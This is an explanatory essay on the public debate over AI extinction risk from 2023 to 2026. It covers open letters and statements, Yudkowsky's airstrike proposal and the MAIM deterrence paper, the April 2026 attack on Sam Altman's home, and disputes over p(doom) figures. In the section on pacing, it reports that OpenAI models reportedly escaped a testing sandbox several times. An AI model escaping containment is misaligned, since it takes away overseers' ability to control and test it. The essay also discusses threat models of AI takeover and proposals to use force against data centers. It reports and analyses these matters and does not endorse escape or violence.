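The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published the second statement on May 30, 2023. In a single sentence of 22 words, its signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger had suggested using a single sentence so that people who disagreed about details could all sign it.

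The statement described a worse danger than the pause letter had and demanded much less. It named extinction outright but mentioned no pause, regulator or other measure. More than 100 professors of AI signed it, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, though none of them had signed the letter in March. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called the statement a "coming out" for industry leaders and said many people in the field privately shared the worries of the supposed "handful of doomers".

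The May statement did better with powerful people than the March letter, so the word "extinction" was not enough to repel them. Within days Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". The White House press secretary, asked about the statement, said that the risks of AI had to be reduced before its opportunities could be seized.

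Altman and Gates both criticised the pause letter in April and then signed the extinction statement within two months. Because the same men responded each time, their reputations cannot explain the change. They, at least, seem to have objected to the letter's demand for a pause. Altman also had a commercial reason to dislike it. A ban on training anything more powerful than GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI, which already had GPT-4, while most of its rivals could have kept training until they caught up. The extinction statement was a sentence about global priorities and required nothing of the company.

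The statement still met plenty of hostility, but more of it was now about the signatories. The Columbia Journalism Review quoted a tweet in which Bender accused "AI bros" of shouting "Look a monster!" to distract people from data theft and energy use. Gebru criticised warnings about AI's agency from people who had put billions of dollars into AI companies. In June, a *Nature* editorial, excerpted on the AI Now Institute's website, argued that doomsday talk helped technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. The suspicion that warnings are marketing fitted the May statement much better than the March letter, which had called for a halt to work on the companies' most important product. The companies' own leaders had signed the May statement without committing themselves to anything.

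The call for a pause kept the AI companies' leaders from signing the March letter. They did sign the extinction statement in May, which made the warning look self-serving to people who already distrusted them. Meyer (2023) put Altman in the headline of *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, much as reporters had done with Musk in March.

### From pausing to pacing

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute renewed the call for a halt with its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement sought a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, former Trump chief strategist Steve Bannon and former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice. More than 100,000 people signed it, but the heads of the leading AI companies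 again did not sign.

Nine months later, employees of those companies published a statement of their own.

| Date | Who spoke | What they asked for | Danger they named |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Researchers and technology figures, with the Future of Life Institute | Six months or more without training anything above GPT-4 | Propaganda, lost jobs, replacement by nonhuman minds, loss of control |
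| May 2023 | Scientists and heads of AI companies, with the Center for AI Safety | Global priority, with no specific measure | Extinction |
| October 2025 | Scientists, politicians and celebrities, with the Future of Life Institute | A ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public wants it | A range from economic obsolescence to extinction |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies | US support for tools to slow AI progress if necessary | AI that improves faster than people can understand or control |
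| November 2026 | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Shared limits on capability that loosen as safeguards improve | Loss of human control over the future |

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' letter, said that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to control them. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter.

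The employees asked for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Some reporters made the request sound stronger, as in ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Some signatories also used more alarmed language than the official text. In a personal comment published beside it, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described a "deadly race" and wrote that people must coordinate "to survive".

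In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models and that progress would "still seem fast". Altman and Musk responded favourably. In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for legislation. These include placing outside evaluators inside the labs with the same access as employees, and setting a speed limit to prevent AI systems from taking over the work of building better AI systems.

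In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

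OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10, and better models score lower. Perplexity was, at least in principle, more precise than the threshold in the 2023 letter, which was anything "more powerful" than GPT-4, with no specified way to measure power.

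Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores, which labs rarely share, and offered to work on common measures. But he warned that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Labs could also game the measure, and a limit based on it would encourage them to put more effort into that second stage. The disagreement was about how to design a limit, whereas in 2023 the same two companies had not supported any limit of this kind.

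### New words, new speakers or new events?

The gentler wording probably helped. "Pace" sounds less drastic than "pause", and a company could more easily endorse the July letter's request for future options than an immediate halt. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because Amodei used much stronger language in September and still won Altman's approval. The OpenAI proposal also raised frightening subjects, with Altman and Brockman writing that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control of the future.

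Altman and Amodei had both already signed the extinction statement in 2023, and insiders had warned of the dangers several times since. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety-motivated resignations or mass statements from leading labs after 2023, including the departure of OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in May 2024. Sutskever's resignation did not lead the companies to propose limits. In 2026, for the first time, so many employees and several of their leaders asked for limits at the same time that each company could support the idea with less fear of being the only one.

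The July letter came after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them during testing. After another escape at OpenAI in September, the company temporarily paused training and testing of its most capable models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". The 2023 letter had asked all AI companies for such a pause. Amodei said one reason he changed his mind was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

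These are the companies' own explanations, and they are also consistent with self-interest. Shared limits protect a cautious company from being overtaken by rivals, but they could also protect a leader's position. Karpf raised roughly this suspicion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He did not think the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

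Events still look like the best explanation for why people inside the companies changed their minds. Altman's record is the closest thing to a test of this. He criticised the pause letter in April 2023, signed a warning about extinction in May, and was proposing limits by November 2026. He already believed in 2023 that AI could be catastrophic, but that belief alone did not lead him to accept a limit. The accidents and the faster progress came between the warning and his proposals. Competition from Anthropic also grew in that period, so it is impossible to separate fear from commercial calculation with any confidence.

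Outside the companies, some reactions were no warmer. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in a conservative publication, called Amodei an effective altruist and perhaps the country's most annoying chief executive. Its full headline told him to "Shut Up And Dribble", a taunt originally aimed at a basketball player who talked about politics. Amodei had promised cures for major diseases in his opening paragraph and had not asked for a halt. On the other side, Mowshowitz, who has long worried about AI catastrophe, was frustrated that Amodei felt obliged to begin with AI's great potential (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

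The companies have also agreed to very little so far. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. In 2023 many people dismissed the pause letter because nobody could enforce it, and the 2026 proposals have the same weakness.

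## Talk of force: the TIME article, a deterrence plan and the 2026 attacks

Most people who call for limits on AI are vague about what should happen to a country that ignores the limits, but Eliezer Yudkowsky was specific. In TIME on March 29, 2023, days after the pause letter, he proposed a worldwide treaty that governments would enforce with airstrikes if necessary. Journalists were still bringing up the airstrike proposal three years later. By then, somebody had thrown a firebomb at Sam Altman's home and OpenAI was blaming the "doomers".

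### The argument in TIME

Yudkowsky argued that building superhuman AI with anything like present methods would most likely kill everyone. Researchers had needed more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the models of 2023, and he thought making a superhuman system safe could take at least half as long. Scientists usually learn from their failures, but he believed nobody would survive the first failure here. He therefore considered a six-month pause too short and refused to sign the letter that asked for one.

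Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of GPUs, or specialised chips, that companies use to train their most capable models. He also wanted them to track every GPU sold and cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a model. The cap would fall over the years, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computing power. Governments and armies would not be exempt.

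A ban like this fails if one country stays out and builds the system anyway. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence agencies found such a country assembling a computing cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted them to accept some risk of nuclear war in doing so, and to treat preventing extinction by AI as a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange.

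Whether that is reasonable depends mostly on the odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that enforcing the treaty adds a 10 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills two billion people. That is 200 million expected deaths. If AI is otherwise almost certain to kill all eight billion people and the treaty halves that chance, it saves about four billion lives in expectation, and the risk of war is worth taking. If the chance of extinction is only 1 percent and the treaty halves it, the treaty saves 40 million lives in expectation, a fifth of the expected deaths from war. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is close to certain on the present course. Few AI researchers put the odds nearly that high, so a reader could accept every other step of his argument and still find the conclusion appalling.

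### Laughter and headlines

The article came up at the White House press briefing within a day, on March 30. Peter Doocy of Fox News first asked about the pause letter. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, replied that the administration had already published principles that covered many of the letter's concerns and that a "comprehensive process" was under way. Doocy then quoted an unnamed expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had written that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed "that does not sound good". The White House transcript (2023) records laughter. Jean-Pierre remarked on Doocy's delivery, repeated that there was a process, and moved on with "Thank you for the drama." Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* presented the exchange as a comic moment about a robot apocalypse.

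The same official took a pause call seriously and laughed at an extinction warning a minute later, but Doocy had phrased the second question as a joke. Two months afterwards, the White House soberly answered a question about the extinction statement, whose signatories carried far more weight. The speakers and the delivery probably mattered at least as much as the prediction. The laughter also can't have been a reaction to the airstrikes, because nobody at the briefing mentioned them.

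The press did mention the strikes. AI Magazine's *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed* opened with "We may have to bomb rogue data centres to save humanity." Vice said in its headline that an AI theorist thought nuclear war preferable to advanced AI, and objected that such a strike by the US or China on the other "would start a war, full stop". Futurism wrote that Yudkowsky wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary", a phrase he had not used and that suggests far more than action by governments. It still concluded that his view might be worth hearing.

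Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that people had been told the article proposed a nuclear strike, which it did not. He meant a conventional strike, and the nuclear risk came from possible retaliation. He wanted the threat made public well in advance so that no government would misjudge it and stumble into a war. He also rejected the charge that he had called for violence. Lawful force by states is different from one person attacking another, and he argued that every law rests on force because people who defy it go to jail. He said he had merely been frank about the force his proposed law would require.

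Yudkowsky was right about nuclear first use, and his distinction between states and individuals is important. Vice's headline was harsh, but it paraphrased something he had written, since he did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing nuclear war. The word "lawful" is also doubtful. A treaty normally binds only the countries that sign it, and Yudkowsky conceded that striking a country outside the agreement would be extraordinary. He cited as a precedent Israel's destruction of an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but the UN Security Council unanimously condemned that attack as a violation of the UN Charter.

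Some people who shared his fears thought he had damaged the field's credibility with officials and AI companies. Others replied that anyone who believed AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons would want roughly what he proposed, and that he was unusual only in spelling it out. Neither side had much evidence about how the wider public had reacted to the proposal.

### The same threat as a deterrence plan

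In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, whose center had published the extinction statement, released the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. He wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. The paper also discusses attacks on data centers.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reasoned that a state that built superintelligence first might dominate the others, while a state that lost control of it might endanger them. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whether it is going well or badly. They also have the means, because a large AI project is hard to hide and easy to damage. Their options range from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and "kinetic strikes on datacenters", meaning bombing or missile attacks. A government that expects this response will hesitate to race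 for superintelligence. The three called this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described relations between the leading AI powers.

The plan has much in common with the TIME article. In both, superintelligence could be a catastrophe for everyone, data centers are the weak point, and a government may end up bombing one in another country. Both depend on making the threat clear beforehand, in the hope that nobody has to carry it out. They differ in who was speaking, to whom, and what the force was for.

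| | Yudkowsky in TIME | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2023 | March 2025 |
| Authors | Co-founder of a small nonprofit | An AI safety researcher and two technology executives |
| Main audience | Readers of a news magazine | Officials and security specialists |
| Danger that justifies force | Everyone dies, whoever builds the system | A rival gains dominance or loses control of its AI |
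| Who would use force | Countries in a treaty, against any country that defies the ban | Rival powers, against each other's projects |
| What happens to AI | Large training runs stop indefinitely | Countries keep developing it and competing, but avoid a dash for superintelligence |

Hendrycks and his co-authors did not want a moratorium. They thought armies would want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that nobody could verify compliance.

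Their paper met a calmer response than the TIME article. Much of the reaction to the article had been about whether Yudkowsky was a crank or a warmonger, whereas specialists argued over whether the paper's plan would work. Analysts at RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence and whether threats of sabotage would make the competition more stable. Yudkowsky's institute published suggestions for improving the plan. TechCrunch's headline was about Schmidt arguing against a "Manhattan Project" for AI, so many readers saw a plan that included possible missile strikes as a call for restraint.

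Too much changed at once to conclude that security framing made the same idea respectable. Hendrycks promoted an extinction warning in 2023 and a security strategy in 2025, and defense specialists gave the second a hearing. But Schmidt had chaired a US government commission on AI and national security, and officials were used to hearing from him. Readers also had two more years to get used to the idea of superintelligence by 2025. A long strategy paper attracts different critics from a magazine article, and describing what rival states are likely to do is less provocative than demanding that they do it. Yudkowsky had also asked for an end to the whole enterprise, which would have cost AI companies far more than MAIM would. A proper test would show similar readers the same proposed strike, under the same author's name, and change only the reason given for it.

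A later case suggests that security framing offers limited protection from criticism. In the late summer of 2026, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said that US agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including espionage and military strikes on data centers, against a Chinese project to build human-level AI. Although Stokes is a former White House official and was talking about rivalry with China, OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, described the recommendation as "widely criticized as reckless". The entry attributes the idea to a CNAS report, while the South China Morning Post, quoted in Quick Luddite Notes' *Look who wants to start another war!*, attributed it to remarks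 at an online event.

Stokes at least proposed the strikes to people who might one day order them, and governments now discuss such targets openly. In April 2026, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #71* relayed a WIRED report that Iran had threatened American AI data centers in the Middle East because the US was using AI to choose military targets in Iran, a threat unrelated to superintelligence or extinction.

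### The attacks of April 2026

Early on April 10, 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to a gate but injured nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, later that morning at OpenAI's headquarters. Security staff said he had threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

The best evidence of motive is a document that police say he was carrying. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), the FBI's affidavit, describes three parts. One, titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction", discussed AI's danger to humanity. In another, the writer said that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that he had to lead by example if he was to urge others to kill. The last was a letter to Altman, which said that survival would be "a sign from the divine". Two days later, there were reports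 of gunfire near the same house. *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*, an article in Gizmodo, noted that police had released the first suspects, and nobody has established a motive. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) counted both incidents as attacks on the home, but the authorities had attributed only the first to hatred of AI.

Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes incendiary devices. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced the charges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). The US attorney said his office would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials. Moreno-Gama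 also faces state charges, including attempted murder, and a possible sentence of 19 years to life, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026).

His lawyers have concentrated on his mental health. Courthouse News reported that his public defender told the state court he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. Prosecutors complained that most of the doctor's report they received was blacked out. After a hearing on July 8, the defender said the defendant had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but the defence was not pursuing that option then.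 The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. As of the July hearing, he had not been tried, and he is presumed innocent.

OpenAI executives spoke about the rhetoric around AI before the court had decided what caused the attack. Altman wrote on the day that he empathised with "anti-technology sentiments" and that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, went further the following week. He told the San Francisco Standard that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". He attributed to "doomers" a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had accused campaigners in 2023 of selling panic, read some of the defendant's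 online posts and concluded that "AI existential risk" rhetoric had shaped a long process of radicalisation, according to the NonZero Newsletter.

The groups under suspicion quickly condemned the attack. The head of the Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day (*FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home*, 2026). The protest group PauseAI said that violence was "antithetical to everything we stand for". It said Moreno-Gama had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, but had no other involvement with the group (The Decoder, *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home*, 2026). PauseAI and the more confrontational group Stop AI still spent the following days answering questions about the attack (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026).

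Yudkowsky returned to the distinction he had drawn in 2023. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he described a treaty his institute had since drafted, under which the chips used for large AI systems would be kept in a limited number of data centers and run only under international supervision. He acknowledged that this involved force, but of a kind "meant to be predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". A government can read the treaty and decide not to break it, while someone whose house is firebombed at night has no such choice. The practical case against individual attacks is just as strong, since killing one executive would leave every other company free to carry on.

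Gizmodo replied to Lehane that AI executives had been doomers themselves when it suited them. In 2015, Altman said that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He later described the bad case as "lights-out for all of us", and he signed the extinction statement. If frightening words lead unstable people to violence, Altman's reached a larger audience than PauseAI's. A company that wants less regulation also gains by linking its critics to a firebombing. These facts make Lehane a poor judge of the cause, though they don't show that he was wrong about it.

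### Does extinction talk breed violence?

The claim is plausible on its face, because someone who believes that a handful of executives are about to kill everyone on Earth can convince himself that almost anything is justified. A commentator quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community for the attacks, but acknowledged that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a licence for extreme action. That seems a fair description of the risk, and the document in the Altman case is direct evidence that one man reasoned this way, if he wrote it.

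It is much harder to show that he would have been peaceful without the warnings. A person in acute psychosis may build a delusion out of whatever frightening material they find. He had other influences too. The Wall Street Journal found, as Gizmodo noted, that Moreno-Gama had called for "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is charged with murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. The anger that made Mangione famous was about health care. The accused may have taken his motive from the extinction warnings and the idea of targeting a chief executive from somewhere else.

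A week before the attack on Altman's home, somebody shot at the house of an Indianapolis city councilmember who had voted to approve a local data center. The attacker left a note that said "NO DATA CENTERS", according to a local television report summarised in the CAIS newsletter. Nothing in the report connects the attacker's grievance with human extinction. The shooting is relevant to the choice of message because people who want AI safety campaigners to talk about concrete harms instead of extinction sometimes recommend local data centers as a topic.

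Fortune (2026), reporting Lehane's plea for calmer language, linked Americans' growing rejection of AI to a stream of warnings about jobs, electricity bills and children. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article reported that experts saw parallels with the Industrial Revolution. English textile workers in that period smashed machines that threatened their wages, long before people feared that a new technology would kill everyone.

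Two incidents can't establish which kind of message is more dangerous. A comparison would require knowing how many people heard each warning and how many of them turned violent, and so few have turned violent that a single new case could reverse the result. The danger isn't negligible even though such violence is rare. If a message pushed one listener in ten million to violence, a campaign that reached 100 million people would produce ten attackers, and nobody could identify them in advance. The content of the message may matter more for who is targeted. A person who fears extinction has reason to blame the heads of AI companies, while one who hates a data center has reason to blame whoever approved it.

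How campaign groups handle volatile members may also matter. Stop AI, founded in 2024, wants a ban on artificial general intelligence, and police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. In late 2025 one of its leaders said that a co-founder had punched him in an argument over the organisation. The group expelled the co-founder, who disappeared days later. The remaining members feared that he might attack OpenAI and warned the company and the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack followed, and he was still missing in July 2026.

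Lehane could fairly cite this as a sign that fear of AI attracts or produces dangerous people. But other activists with the same fear noticed the danger and reported it, which they could do because they knew the man. PauseAI had much less chance of spotting trouble in someone who had posted 34 messages in two years on a server open to anyone. If this is typical, an organised movement with real members may be safer than an audience of people who read the same warnings alone, although one expulsion is very little evidence.

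The attack does not seem to have made the subject too sensitive to discuss, even for the company it targeted. In July, three months after the attack, OpenAI endorsed its employees' request for a way to slow AI down, and in November Altman wrote about the loss of human control over the future. It is harder to judge how much the attack damaged public trust in PauseAI and Stop AI, which had no part in it. The experiments on radical flanks are a poor guide because they tested how people react to an organised group with extreme tactics, not to a lone attacker whom every group had disowned.

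## Odds of doom and the word "doomer"

"Doomer", the insult Chris Lehane used after the attack on Altman's home, shares a root with p(doom). In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, made national news when he wrote on Twitter that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. A colleague, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned over similar fears, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

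### What "10%" leaves open

A p(doom) figure means little until the speaker explains what counts as doom, when it would happen and what it depends on. Hubinger at least gave an outcome and a ten-year deadline. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted his post correctly but then described it as a chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030", which shortens the deadline to about four years.

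Some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, but others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, as Scribner (2026) explained in the Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Scribner gives Dario Amodei's estimate as 10% to 25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei as saying that something might go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which humanity could survive.

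Lists of these figures hide such differences. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, at 46%. In a 2023 post, Christiano gave 46% as the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He also gave 22% for an AI takeover and 20% for most people dying within those ten years, and the list could have used any of the three.

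Some estimates use a much lower bar still. Scribner's article on how AI might kill everyone includes a chart in which experts give AI's dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The figures come from a survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a financial crash that killed nobody would qualify. The experts thought 18 of 24 risks had a better than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

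The conditions attached to a forecast matter just as much. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September, wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Someone who expects researchers to solve alignment in time could agree with this and still have a p(doom) near zero. Conditions can also change forecasts on other subjects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the typical expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same until 2040. When asked to assume rapid AI progress, the typical expert gave a 25% chance that two of today's large democracies would turn authoritarian.

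The table shows four hypothetical researchers who each tell a reporter that their p(doom) is 10%. For each one, it lists some invented further beliefs and the resulting chance that AI kills everyone within ten years.

| What the researcher means by "10%" | What else the researcher believes | Chance that AI kills everyone within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone within ten years | Nothing else is needed | 10% |
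| AI kills everyone within ten years if someone builds superintelligence in that time | There is a 30% chance that someone does, and no danger otherwise | 3% |
| AI kills everyone or permanently takes power from humanity, at any time | Half of these cases are extinctions, and a fifth of the extinctions come within ten years | 1% |
| AI causes a disaster within ten years that kills a million people or costs $100 billion | Such a disaster would almost never kill everyone | Close to 0% |

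In the third row, for instance, the calculation is 10% × 1/2 × 1/5 = 1%. The reporter could truthfully write that all four put doom at 10%.

### What AI researchers say

Many current estimates of the odds of doom start at about 10%. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Alex Turner, who used to work at DeepMind, told a summit in October 2026 that AI had a one in three chance of killing humanity within ten years (EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026)). In August, Geoffrey Hinton gave 10% to 20% on CNN and added that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

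Scribner reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the odds of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". People who give a number in public are not a random sample of the field, and someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand rarely gets television coverage for it. A team that surveyed AI researchers complained that the researchers' range of views was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people" (Tech Brew, 2025).

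The standard survey of researchers' odds comes from the research group AI Impacts. Its 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used it as the human benchmark this November. The most general question asked how likely AI progress was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline or condition. Because the question combined extinction with disempowerment, a researcher who expects everyone to die could give the same answer as one who expects people to live on under machine rule.

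Among the 1,321 researchers who answered that question, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high odds; the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. A journalist could accurately report either number. For a version of the question with a 100-year deadline, the mean was 14.4%, so respondents seem to place most of the risk within a century.

AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 people to take its survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers. He declined because many questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In reply to critics, AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that three of four differently worded questions produced a median of 5%, and the fourth produced 10%. That addresses the worry about a single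 odd phrasing, but it doesn't really answer Dietterich's objection, since all four questions were about extinction or something like it.

Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and extinction was not the main answer (Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). The two surveys are compatible, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation.

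Estimates depend even more on who is asked than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that organisers asked the audience at a Harvard event on the subject a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. The mean answer before anyone had spoken was 50.5%.

Kauk put the original question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than people's answers covered. Kauk doubts that these are independent judgments, partly because 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Someone who asks a chatbot to check Hubinger's 10% may therefore get a similar number and take it as confirmation, in which case the chatbot has added to an availability cascade by repeating the estimate.

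### Whether to state the odds at all

The case for numbers is partly about honesty. In the posts announcing his resignation, Coxon wrote that senior people at AI companies "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private (Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). This is easier to do with words than with numbers. Christiano warned that week of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). Some readers would have taken "meaningful" to mean 1% and others 40%. Hubinger's statement was harder to misread in that way.

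Numbers also let people see disagreements that a phrase like "serious risk" would hide. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI forecasting systems estimate the chance of disasters of different sizes. The systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%. This contradicts Hubinger, because if AI kills everyone by 2036, it has also killed a billion people by 2050.

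Numerical odds also make it easy to compare AI with other dangers. Axios explained that 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but hardly anyone would accept that risk from a plane or a drug. People who want AI slowed down quote the figure to get that reaction.

Critics call the comparison false. Engineers can count flights and crashes, and a forecaster who predicts a 10% chance of rain can check whether it rained on about a tenth of such days. Gold (2026) pointed out in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has seen AI cause an extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. Journalists who hear "10%" from a head of alignment science will nonetheless assume it is an expert's calculation. Shendruk made the same complaint and added that the statistic has "a ridiculous name". Harford suspected that people often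 make such forecasts to get attention, and doubted that the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) estimates was a good way to begin a serious conversation.

A single number also leaves out the reasons behind it. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's technology podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their views of cause and effect, and much less in their values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree that extinction would be unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence might help answer those questions, but a listener who hears only "99.99%" and "close to zero" has no reasoning to check.

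Most of these objections are weaker when the number comes with an outcome, a date and an argument, though few headlines have room for all three. Researchers can also ask people whether the risk is more than they would tolerate, which people can answer without knowing whether it is 3% or 30%. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey that the Future of Life Institute supported, most national security professionals judged the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe to be at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership.

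### From giving up to campaigning

"Doomer" is older than the dispute about AI. In the 2000s, members of internet forums about peak oil (the moment when world oil production starts to fall) used it for those who expected shortages to bring down industrial civilisation. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan created a cartoon Doomer, a lonely, chain-smoking man in his early twenties who no longer expected anything to improve. Climate campaigners used the word for people who thought it was too late to prevent disaster. The climate scientist Michael Mann argued that "doomism" could hold back action much as denial does, because people who believe they have lost stop trying.

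In each of these settings, a doomer is someone who has given up, so the word makes the AI campaigners now called doomers sound as if they have no hope. Yet they draft treaties, lobby officials and protest outside company offices, which would be pointless if catastrophe were certain.

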